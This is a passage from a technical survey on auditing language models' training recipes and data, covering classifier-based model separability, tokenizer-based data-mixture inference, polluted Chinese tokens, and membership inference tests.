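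In a separate run, the team kept the initial weights fixed and changed only the order of the training data. The token-counting classifier did better than when only the initial weights changed, and about as well as when both changed. Data order seems to affect how often a model uses particular words, while the initial weights have little influence. The team suggests that early updates may have cumulative effects, or that a model may be more sensitive to the data it was trained on last.

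These differences shrink as training continues. Suzuki and colleagues extended some runs to 1 trillion tokens and tested them at six points along the way. The longer the models had trained on the same data, the less accurately the classifier told them apart, whether they differed in initial weights or in data order.

### The same-recipe baseline

To support a claim that two models have different recipes, a researcher has to show that they are easier to separate than two models with the same recipe. The same-recipe baseline is how well a given method separates models that differ only in random seed or data order. For the fine-tuned classifier and the 1-billion-parameter models above, this baseline is 46.1% in a three-way test.

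Comparing this with the 85.0% for six families requires adjusting for their different chance levels. A crude way is to calculate the share of the possible gain over chance that a classifier achieves, which is (a − c) / (1 − c) for accuracy a and chance level c.

- For the six families, it is (0.850 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167), or 82%.
- For the three seeds, it is (0.461 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 19%.

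On this scale, the difference between families is over four times the difference between seeds. Size scores 33%, learning rate 24%, weight decay about 15% and initial weights 10%.

The figures of 82% and 19% are not strictly comparable, partly because the scale depends on the number of models. Suppose one model is unmistakable and the others are identical to each other. With three models, the best possible classifier is right two-thirds of the time and scores 50%. With six, it is right a third of the time and scores 20%, even though the models are no more alike. The larger set scores lower in this example, so the number of candidates probably doesn't explain why the families score so much higher.

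The public models also have about seven times as many parameters as those in the seed experiment. They differ from each other in data, tokenizer, architecture and length of training all at once, so no part of the 82% accuracy can be attributed to any one of these. The comparison supports only the conclusion that more than chance variation separates the families. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the separation largely to the training data, which is plausible given the leftover web labels and the lower accuracies when the data was the same.

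The baseline is more informative for small differences in recipe. The classifier told models with different weight decay apart less accurately than models with different seeds. The models with different weight decay all shared one seed, which two companies' models would never do. An outsider comparing two companies' models could not tell the effect of weight decay from ordinary variation. Models with different learning rates were only slightly easier to tell apart than models with different seeds, and the model with the lowest rate also did worse on most benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have been detecting a weaker model.

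A classifier using only token counts identified which of three sizes a model was with 39.0% accuracy, and which of three seeds with 44.5% accuracy. It would therefore miss even a threefold difference in size between neighboring models. A baseline measured with one classifier therefore can't be used to judge the results of another.

It also rests on very few models. The reported error of 1.6 percentage points for the seed experiment comes from different random splits of the generated texts. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary with three other seeds, which would require training more models.

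A researcher who wants a baseline for a particular study would ideally proceed as follows.

1. Train at least three models with the same recipe and different seeds.
2. Give them the prompts from the study and use the same decoding settings.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on the same number of replies per model, with the same number of candidates.
4. Repeat with other seeds to see how much the result varies.

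Suzuki and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training texts. A weak but real difference between seeds can therefore look larger just because the classifier had more examples.

Nobody outside the company can follow this procedure for a closed model, so the baseline has to come from smaller open ones. That baseline could be too high, since commercial models train on far more than 100 billion tokens, which should make seeds matter less. It could also be too low, since commercial models go through several stages of post-training, each with its own randomness. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same instruction data in different orders, and a classifier told three of the resulting models apart with 40.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 40.8% when the data order was the same but the base models had different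 pretrained weights. The study did not test preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

Other studies confirm that a seed has lasting effects. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by prediction biases that come from the random initial weights and exist before any training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that small Qwen-style models kept such seed-specific fingerprints even when trained on the same data in the same order. These findings are compatible with the text classifiers' decline over training, because these methods need access to a model's parameters and can detect traces that barely affect the text.

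### What separability means for a single behavior

With two models, the best possible classifier's share of the possible gain equals the total variation distance between the models' outputs. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one kind of reply. It is 0 if they produce every reply equally often and 1 if their replies never overlap. A real classifier may miss some of the differences, so its share gives a lower estimate of the distance.

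This lets us compare the flattery example with the accuracy figures in this literature. With praise rates of 40% and 15%, the gap for this kind of reply is 0.25, so a classifier that could see only whether a reply contained praise would be right 62.5% of the time. A large difference in behavior can therefore produce only modest classifier accuracy.

Conversely, a classifier could tell two models apart 97% of the time even if they flattered people equally often, because one uses the word "certainly" more and the other uses more bullet points. A classifier trained to name the source uses whatever distinguishes the models most easily, which may be unrelated to the behavior under study. For the flattery question, the more relevant baseline is how much the rate of praise varies between models trained with the same recipe and different seeds. If such models ranged from 15% to 40%, variation between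 seeds could explain the original observation without any difference in training choices.

### How fine-tuning data changes separability

Sun and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they controlled the fine-tuning data. In the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, on the same UltraChat dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The accuracy of a two-way classifier fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. On the scale above, that is a fall from 93% to about 20%. (The accuracy for the four sizes of Qwen2.5 is also 59.8%, by coincidence, but chance there is 25%.)

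The second experiment held the base model constant. The team had Llama and Gemma instruct models answer the UltraChat prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

These experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model's text may reveal more about its fine-tuning data than about its pretraining. Two models can look completely different even though they share every pretraining choice, or similar even though different companies pretrained them on different corpora. A researcher therefore can't conclude that two chat models had different pretraining data because a classifier tells them apart with 97% accuracy, or that they share a base model because they are hard to tell apart.

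This applies most clearly to supervised fine-tuning of small models, the only case the team tested. Reinforcement learning in commercial post-training may add habits that appear in no example reply. The effect of the shared dialogues might also be weaker on prompts unlike those in UltraChat.

A classifier can also easily tell apart models known to be related. Modarres and colleagues tested three pairs in which one model had learned from the other. Their classifier's accuracy was 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, 77.9% for Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B. By comparison, its accuracy was 66.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. High separability is therefore not evidence that one model did not learn from another. Tests designed to identify a teacher address that question.

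### Leave-one-out similarity

A classifier can also rank models by similarity. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 to their five chat models, trained a classifier on five of the six, and gave it responses from the sixth. The test was closed-set, so the classifier assigned every response to one of the five models it was trained on. The team treated the model that received the most responses as the closest match to the sixth, and repeated the procedure, leaving out each model in turn.

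When Grok was left out of the training data, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Leaving out Claude or Gemini gave a similar result, with most of the omitted model's responses assigned to ChatGPT. When DeepSeek was left out, 76.0% of its responses were assigned to Phi-4. These results alone don't show that the developers of Grok, Claude and Gemini trained their models on ChatGPT's outputs.

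The test can't show which of two models learned from the other, or whether either did. With ChatGPT left out, the classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4. The ChatGPT version in the study was GPT-4o from August 2024, and Microsoft published its technical report on Phi-4 that December. GPT-4o is therefore very unlikely to descend from Phi-4, so either Phi-4 learned from ChatGPT's outputs or the two resemble each other for some other reason.

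The percentages are also hard to interpret because the classifier must assign every response to one of the five candidates. It learns what distinguishes them from each other, such as Claude's use of "according to the text". It may assign a sixth model's response to one candidate only because the response lacks the distinctive habits of the other four. If ChatGPT has the most ordinary style of the five, most such responses will be assigned to it. The 82.8% would be much more informative if we knew how often the classifier would assign ChatGPT the responses of a model with no connection to it. Such a model is hard to find because developers train on the web, and much of the web now contains ChatGPT's text.

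Models trained on the same data can resemble each other as closely as a fine-tuned model resembles its base. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared 32 open-weight models using a method that needs token-level access. They gave each model 250 short prompts, recorded its 20 most probable next tokens, and measured how much two models' lists overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average overlap was 0.22 for models with no documented relationship, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.48 for models with the same training data but no shared weights. Correcting for vocabulary changed the last two figures to 0.33 and 0.35.

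Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model most similar to a fine-tuned model is its base. They took five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model, and ranked 33 candidates by similarity to each. The true base came first once and second four times. The model ranked above it was usually a close relative, such as another model fine-tuned from the same base. When they removed the true base from the candidates, a model from the same developer as the base came first in all five cases. When they removed the close relatives as well, the top candidate led the runner-up by less than 1% in four cases.

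A narrow lead may therefore mean that the true source is missing. Wu and colleagues did not set a threshold for the lead because they had no independent set of models to test one on. A researcher who uses leave-one-out similarity can at least report the runner-up, check which model ranks first when the winner is removed, and include models whose history is known.

Dropping the list of candidates only partly solves the problem, because a detector can still default to a familiar lab. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The team considered whether the models might have inherited Claude's style, perhaps through distillation, or whether the detectors might have failed to recognize the models and named a familiar lab instead.

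To distinguish these, the researchers looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most open-weight models that the detectors mistook for Claude, the explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was a fallback guess. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted the same dry wit as in Claude's texts, and a separate style analysis found the same shift. The percentages alone would not have revealed this difference, since Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had also attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, while finding far fewer of Claude's traits in them.

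## Estimating a data mixture from a tokenizer

A published tokenizer gives more direct evidence about the data mixture than a classifier does. OpenAI and Anthropic leave this mixture out of their EU summaries. Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, and the usual algorithm produces an ordered list that depends on how often each string appeared in that sample. A researcher can use this list to estimate the share of each language or domain without querying the model. Because the tokenizer has to exist before pretraining starts, the method can't reveal anything about post-training.

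### How byte-pair encoding works

Most modern language models use a tokenizer built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. BPE builds a vocabulary in five steps.

1. Split the text into words, so that no token can span two words. This step is called pretokenization.
2. Split each word into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. The 256 possible bytes form the starting vocabulary.
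3. Count every pair of neighboring tokens and find the most frequent pair.
4. Merge this pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add the token to the vocabulary.
5. Update the counts and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, often 100,000 to 200,000 tokens.

If the first merge joins "t" and "h", the word "the" becomes "th" followed by "e", and a later merge may join those two. The algorithm records its merges in order, and the tokenizer applies them in the same order to split new text. Tokens usually receive ID numbers in order of creation, so a string with a low ID was generally common in the sample.

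### What each merge implies about the mixture

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) observes that every merge constrains the corpus, because the merged pair must have been the most frequent pair at that step. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. This pair is rare in prose but common in code, so the corpus must have contained a lot of code.

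Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on two sources, with a share α of the text from source A and 1 − α from source B. A researcher has samples of both and counts how often three pairs occur in each.

| Pair | Per thousand pairs in A | Per thousand pairs in B | Per thousand pairs in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "th" | 30 | 5 | 5 + 25α |
| "ei" | 5 | 25 | 25 − 20α |
| "ou" | 18 | 4 | 4 + 14α |

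The tokenizer's first merge is "th", so "th" must have been at least as frequent as "ei". This requires 5 + 25α ≥ 25 − 20α, which means α is at least 20/45, or about 0.44. The comparison with "ou" doesn't narrow the range further, because "th" is more frequent than "ou" for any α.

The second merge is "ei", ahead of "ou". The first merge did not change the counts of these two pairs, since neither contains a "t" or an "h". So 25 − 20α ≥ 4 + 14α, which means α is at most 21/34, or 0.62. Together, the two merges put source A's share between 44% and 62%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives a constraint for every pair that the algorithm could have chosen instead.

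### The linear program

With many categories, the researcher needs a linear program, a standard method for minimizing a sum subject to a list of inequalities. The main unknowns are the shares α₁ to αₙ of the n categories, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Let m be the pair merged at step t, and let cᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in the sample of category i after the first t − 1 merges. For every other pair p, the constraint is:

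Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p)

The researcher has samples of each category but not the developer's actual text, so sampling noise will make some constraints conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore add slack terms, which are non-negative numbers that measure how far a constraint falls short:

vₜ + vₚ + Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p)

The program finds the shares that minimize the sum of all the slack terms. The merge's term, vₜ, tends to be large if the merged pair was more common in the developer's corpus than in the samples. The competing pair's term, vₚ, tends to be large if that pair is overrepresented in the samples. In the toy case, α = 0.7 would put "ei" at 11 per thousand and "ou" at 13.8, so this value would require 2.8 of slack. The program would select it only if it reduced the slack on other merges by more than that.

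The full program is too large to solve directly because the number of constraints grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Hayase and colleagues made it manageable in three ways.

- They used only the first 30,000 merges at most.
- They stored only the counts that each merge changes, usually a few hundred at most.
- They started from equal shares and no slack, looked for violated constraints, and solved a small program containing only those. They then checked the new solution against all the constraints, added any it violated, and repeated until none remained. The result is also the best solution to the full program.

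Easy cases took a few minutes on ordinary processors, and commercial tokenizers took up to a day.

### Accuracy on known mixtures

To test the method, the team trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on 10 GB of text with randomly chosen proportions. The paper reports errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to the typical error in a category's share, in percentage points.

| What the researcher estimates | Random guessing | Linear program |
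|---|---|---|
| Shares of 10 natural languages | 12 | 0.015 |
| Shares of 10 programming languages | 12 | 0.07 |
| Shares of 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 20 | 1.3 |
| Shares of 10 languages, with samples from a different kind of text | 12 | 1.7 |

Languages are the easiest to separate because their words differ. English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary, so estimates for domains are about 90 times less accurate than those for languages.

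The last row is the most relevant to commercial tokenizers, since outsiders don't have samples from the same source as the developer's corpus. In this test, the team trained the tokenizers on web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia. The error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points, which is still small compared with the average language's 10% share. (The paper describes this result as 100 times better than random in squared error, but against its own random baseline for ten languages the factor is about 50.) Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help. When the samples came from the wrong kind of text, accuracy first improved and then declined as the team added more.

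The researcher may also leave out a category that the developer used. Hayase and colleagues tested this by omitting up to 50 of 112 languages from the solver's input. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the omitted share grew, but were still much more accurate than guessing.

### Estimates for released tokenizers

Applying the method to a released tokenizer takes some preparation.

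1. Compare the merge list with those of older tokenizers and set aside any merges the developer copied. The first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so an analysis of the whole list would mostly describe OpenAI's corpus.
2. Remove merges that training did not produce. Gemma's list opens with 1,395 merges of line breaks, tabs and spaces that someone apparently inserted by hand. Converting a tokenizer from one file format to another can also add redundant merges, such as three different ways to build "the".
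3. Work out the pretokenization rules. Hayase and colleagues found the important ones, such as whether the tokenizer splits text at digits and punctuation, easy to infer from the merges.
4. Collect about 1 GB of text for each category, apply the merges and solve the program.

The team did this with 116 categories. Its estimates describe tokenizers released by mid-2024.

| Tokenizer | Non-English text | Code | English books |
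|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, also used for GPT-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 3.2% | 62.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 32.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 3.7% | 57.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama, also used for Llama 2 | 31.7% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3, new merges only | 48.5% | 30.2% | 8.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.6% | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemma | 28.4% | 25.9% | 12.8% |

Several of these figures agree with what the developers disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English, and the estimated mixture is 99% English. For an earlier Mistral tokenizer, the five most common languages in the estimate are the five that the company says its models handle. Other estimates were new, such as the large share of code in the data for GPT-3.5 and the first Claude models, and the shift toward languages other than English in GPT-4o.

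The estimates for books are less reliable. The study estimated that books made up 7% to 26% of every tokenizer's training data, even GPT-2's, although OpenAI did not deliberately include books in that corpus. Hayase and colleagues suggest that developers may favor books because books use more standard vocabulary. A bias in the method could also explain why the estimates are high for every tokenizer, since domains are the hardest categories to separate and the study's samples may not match the developers' text.

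The GPT-4o estimate remained relevant after 2024 because OpenAI kept the tokenizer. The model card for *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's open-weight models, describes a tokenizer that extends GPT-4o's with tokens for a new chat format. GPT-5 also uses GPT-4o's vocabulary. The best available estimate for the training data of GPT-5's tokenizer is therefore also 39% non-English text, but this describes a sample that OpenAI collected before it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

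### When the tokenizer and the model have different data

The method estimates the mixture of the tokenizer's corpus, but researchers usually want to know the mixture used to train the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) says that five developers (Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek) trained their tokenizers on their models' pretraining data. For GPT-3, however, this is true only in the sense that OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-2's corpus was one part of GPT-3's.

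Meta published the proportions of Llama's pretraining data, so they can be compared directly with the estimates from its tokenizer. Web pages made up 82% of the data, and code, books and Wikipedia made up 4.5% each. The tokenizer estimates are 11.3% English web pages, 19.2% code and 23.1% books. Another 31.7% is non-English text, although Llama's pretraining data was mostly English.

The domain figures alone could be wrong by several points, but the language figure is harder to attribute to error. Llama's tokenizer starts from characters instead of bytes, which makes the method less accurate, but the typical error for such tokenizers was still only about 0.9 points in a test on ten languages. Meta therefore probably trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the one it used for pretraining. This is consistent with Tong and colleagues' table if Meta drew on the same sources but sampled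 the smaller ones more heavily. Inferring the pretraining mixture from the tokenizer would have underestimated the share of web text by a factor of about seven.

Reusing a tokenizer weakens the inference further. The open models OLMo, Pythia and DCLM come from different projects but all use the tokenizer that EleutherAI built for GPT-NeoX, so the method would return the same mixture for all three, whatever their developers trained them on. OpenAI describes gpt-oss's pretraining data as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The model's tokenizer can't confirm that focus, because its ordinary tokens come from GPT-4o's tokenizer.

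A new tokenizer is more informative than a reused one. Developers design tokenizers to suit the models they plan to train, so an increase from 3% to 39% non-English text in the tokenizer's training data is good evidence that OpenAI had decided to put more weight on other languages. It is much weaker evidence that 39% of GPT-4o's pretraining data was non-English.

A developer can also withhold the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the list, using only the vocabulary, and that publishing it gives outsiders a way to extract information about the training data. But withholding the list is not enough if the tokens keep their original ID numbers, because, as Hayase and colleagues point out, a researcher can rebuild the merges from a vocabulary listed in the order its tokens were created. The developer would also have to scramble the IDs.

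### Spam and under-trained tokens

Individual tokens can reveal details of a corpus that its broad proportions do not. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, Chinese speakers noticed that many of the longer Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the more than 1,600 tokens with at least three Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content.

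The team then fine-tuned a language model to label tokens in other vocabularies with the help of search results. They found 48 such tokens in Qwen's vocabulary (1.0% of the long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek's (0.17%). GPT-4's older vocabulary had none, which they interpret as a possible sign of a cleaner corpus. The absence may instead reflect how little Chinese text the tokenizer was trained on, since only about 3% of its corpus was in languages other than English.

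A phrase becomes a token only if it is frequent, so the polluted tokens are strong evidence that OpenAI's tokenizer corpus contained a lot of Chinese spam. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much. They trained tokenizers on public datasets and plotted each token's frequency against its ID, both on logarithmic scales. The points scattered around a straight line, so the researchers could fit upper, middle and lower lines and read off a likely frequency for any ID. They used the name of one adult-film actress, which has ID 185,946, and three related tokens to estimate that pages connected with her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining data. No one outside OpenAI can check this figure, and it depends on the tokenizer and the model having the same corpus.

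The same lead author later extended the approach to arbitrary tokens. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted up to 14 lines instead of one and weighted them by how many known tokens lay nearby. With an even mix of four languages as reference text, the mean relative error fell to 3.00% in one of the better settings. But when the reference text came from a single domain, such as code or Wikipedia, the error averaged 15% and reached 24% in the worst case. They acknowledge that tokenizer and pretraining corpora may differ, but argue that the tokenizer's corpus still reflects the developer's choices about composition.

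The polluted tokens can also be used to check whether the model was trained on the same text as the tokenizer. Models often mishandle under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat Chinese tokens, it succeeded with 96.0% of normal tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated all of them correctly.

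Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o saw the spam in pretraining but not in later stages. They point to a Chinese news page in mC4, a public web dataset, where the article is normal but one gambling phrase appears 67 times at the top and bottom. A filter that judges whole pages could easily let such a page through. A commenter in the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* guesses instead that OpenAI built the tokenizer before cleaning the data. If so, the model may have seen little of the spam.

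The weights of gpt-oss provide some evidence on this. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If a token never occurs in training, weight decay shrinks its embedding toward zero. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings. These were reserved tokens and bytes that hardly occur in ordinary text. The Chinese spam tokens are apparently not among them, which suggests that they appeared at least occasionally in gpt-oss's training data. This favors the first explanation for gpt-oss, though OpenAI may have cleaned GPT-4o's data differently.

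A researcher who finds strange tokens in a vocabulary can infer that similar text was in the tokenizer's corpus. To infer that the model was also trained on that text, the researcher needs another step, such as examining the embeddings. With a closed model, the researcher can only test whether it can repeat and explain the tokens, and a failure has more than one possible cause.

### Testing whether a website was in the tokenizer's corpus

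The vocabulary can also provide evidence about a single source. OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. Such a rare string is very unlikely to have entered the vocabulary unless the corpus included Reddit data. Tong and colleagues used this idea to develop a membership inference test for whole datasets, such as all the pages from one website.

To test whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular website, the paper's best method trains many "shadow" tokenizers on random collections of websites, half of which include that website. It then finds the tokens that appear only when the website is included and counts how many of them are in the target tokenizer's vocabulary. On a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.771.

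Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens are the informative ones when testing whether a tokenizer's training corpus included a particular website. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token. If it occurs 50,000 times elsewhere in the corpus, it will be a token whether or not the developer included the website. If it occurs 700 times elsewhere and 400 times on the website, it will be a token only if the developer included the website. The order of merges adds almost no information here because one website is too small to reorder the common merges, although a whole language is large enough to do so.

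One test for whether a website was in a tokenizer's training corpus splits the website's text with that tokenizer and measures the share of the resulting tokens that are rare. It then subtracts the share produced by shadow tokenizers trained without the website. The evaluation covered 4,133 websites, half of which were in the tokenizer's corpus.

| Vocabulary size | AUC, Tong and colleagues | AUC, Jain and colleagues | Websites found at a 1% false positive rate, Tong and colleagues | Websites found at a 1% false positive rate, Jain and colleagues |
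|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

Larger vocabularies reveal more because they can include rarer strings. The newer test also needs only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. But both tests miss nearly two-thirds of the websites at the strict false positive rate an accusation would require, even with the largest vocabulary.

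These results come from favorable conditions, because the researchers trained their shadow tokenizers on text from the same pool as the target's and with the same procedure. Someone testing OpenAI's tokenizer would know neither the pool nor the exact procedure, and differences between their corpus and OpenAI's could make unrelated strings look like signs of membership. A positive result would also be evidence only that the tokenizer was trained on the text. Showing that the model was trained on it requires a separate test.

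### Tokenizers that developers do not publish

Anthropic has not published a tokenizer for Claude 3 or any later model, so outsiders have tried to reconstruct one. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, asked Claude to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network. Anthropic's servers sent one token at a time, which exposed the boundaries between tokens. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*, a technical report on GitHub, describes a method that uses Anthropic's standalone token-counting service. A researcher subtracts the fixed overhead of a message from each count and can then conclude that any string with a count of 1 is a single token. Testing many strings this way can recover part of the vocabulary.

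A vocabulary recovered this way lacks the order of merges, so it can't be used in the linear program. Hayase and colleagues tested two cruder methods that don't need the order, as baselines for their own. The first assigns each token to the language in which it is most common and counts the tokens for each language. The second needs only token counts. It measures the average number of bytes per token in each language, compares this with the average for a tokenizer trained on that language alone, and uses tokenizers with known mixtures to convert the result into the language's share of the training data.

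For ten languages, the typical error was about 5 percentage points with the first method and 7 with the second, compared with 12 for guessing. Both errors are hundreds of times larger than the linear program's. A researcher who has only token counts can probably identify the languages a developer favored, but can't reliably estimate their percentages. Even identifying the languages assumes a tokenizer similar to those used for calibration, and the vocabulary size of a closed model is usually unknown.

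Token counts are better suited to detecting that a tokenizer has changed. Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement mentioned an updated tokenizer. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) counted 5,039 tokens for one text with Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7. A personal blog post, *opus 4.7* (2026), compared the two models' token counts across 53 languages and found increases of 31% for English prose and 22% for code, but no change for Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese.

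The blogger concludes that Anthropic removed long English tokens from the vocabulary. The unchanged counts support this, since a tokenizer trained from scratch on a new mixture would be unlikely to produce exactly the same counts for so many languages. The rise for English therefore doesn't show that Anthropic used less English text to train Opus 4.7. It also doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 has a new base model. If Anthropic only removed tokens, the old model already had embeddings for all the remaining ones, and further training could have adapted it to the shorter tokens.

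Researchers can also use token counts to test whether two services share a tokenizer, for example when they suspect that one company is reselling another's model. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) sent 30 texts to pairs of models and recorded how many prompt tokens each service reported. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request, so Chen calculated the difference between the two counts for each text. A pair's score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If one service reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other reports 17, 25 and 36, the difference is always 5 and the score is 1.

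On the 12 pairs used to set the threshold, the score perfectly separated models with the same family name from unrelated ones. It did much worse on 12 new pairs. Six could not be scored, mostly because of rate limits or because the counts were unavailable for Google's Gemini models. Among the other six, the test correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones. The two related pairs it misclassified were two versions of Qwen3.8, which agreed on 54% of texts, and two versions of DeepSeek V4, which agreed on 43%.

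Models in the same family can produce different token counts because their tokenizers differ or because the services wrap each message differently. Identical counts show only that two services split and wrap text in the same way. Pythia and OLMo could produce identical counts because both use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, even though different organizations trained them on different data.

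## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A researcher can apply membership inference to the model as well as its tokenizer. The researcher picks a candidate text, computes a score from the model's behavior on it, and classifies it as training data if the score passes a threshold. In the flattery example, the candidates could be public collections of dialogues or preference pairs that reward agreeable replies. Finding such a collection in one developer's training data but not in the other's would be direct evidence that their training recipes differ in a relevant way.

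The best tests for a single text do only moderately better than guessing when researchers carefully match texts from the training data with similar texts that were not in it. Stronger conclusions require many texts, or a data owner who prepared the text before the developer collected it.

### The main scores

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on, so most scores start from the model's loss. For a text x with n tokens, this is

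L(x) = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A low loss suggests membership, but a model can also predict a cliché or a standard legal clause that it never saw. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe several scores that try to correct for this. For each score in the table, a lower value suggests membership.

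| Score | How to compute it | What it corrects for | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Nothing | Log-probability |
| Zlib | L(x) / z(x), where z(x) is the text's size in bits after compression with the program zlib | Repetitive text, which is easy to predict and compresses well | Log-probability |
| Min-K% | The average of −log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability, often 20% | Easy tokens, which it ignores | Log-probability |
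| Reference | L(x) − L′(x), where L′ is the loss of a reference model that has not seen the text | Text that any model finds easy | Log-probability for both models |

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 on a legal clause and 2.4 on an equally long passage from a novel. Judged by loss alone, the clause is more likely to have been in the training data. But if the clause compresses to 1,600 bits and the passage to 2,400, dividing loss by compressed size gives zlib scores of 0.00125 and 0.00100, and the lower score favors the passage. Subtracting a reference model's losses of 1.9 and 2.9 would also favor the passage, with scores of 0.1 for the clause and −0.5 for the passage.

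The reference score works only if the reference model really hasn't seen the text, which is hard to establish for a model trained on the web. Maini and colleagues therefore used reference models trained on synthetic or freely licensed text. (Researchers also use relative likelihoods to look for a model's teacher.)

Few commercial interfaces provide log-probabilities, so all four scores are mainly useful for models with open weights, or when a court orders a developer to give access to them.

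### Why early benchmarks overstated success

To measure a method's error rates, researchers need texts that are known to be in the training data (members) or absent from it (non-members). Since developers rarely publish their training data, researchers have often sorted texts by date. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onward. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the older pages. But the two groups also differ in subject matter, so a method can separate them without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

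In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that "blind" classifiers, which never query the model, can outperform methods that do. The simplest one extracted the dates in each text of the WikiMIA benchmark and classified the text as a member of the training data if none was from 2023 or later. It found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published method, which did use the model, found 43.2%. A blind classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best reported result on all eight benchmarks the team examined.

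| Benchmark | Measure | Best method that used the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers from the months before and after a cutoff | Members found at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

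The last row shows how hard it is to remove the effect of time. Its members and non-members are only a month apart, but the later papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a 2023 conference.

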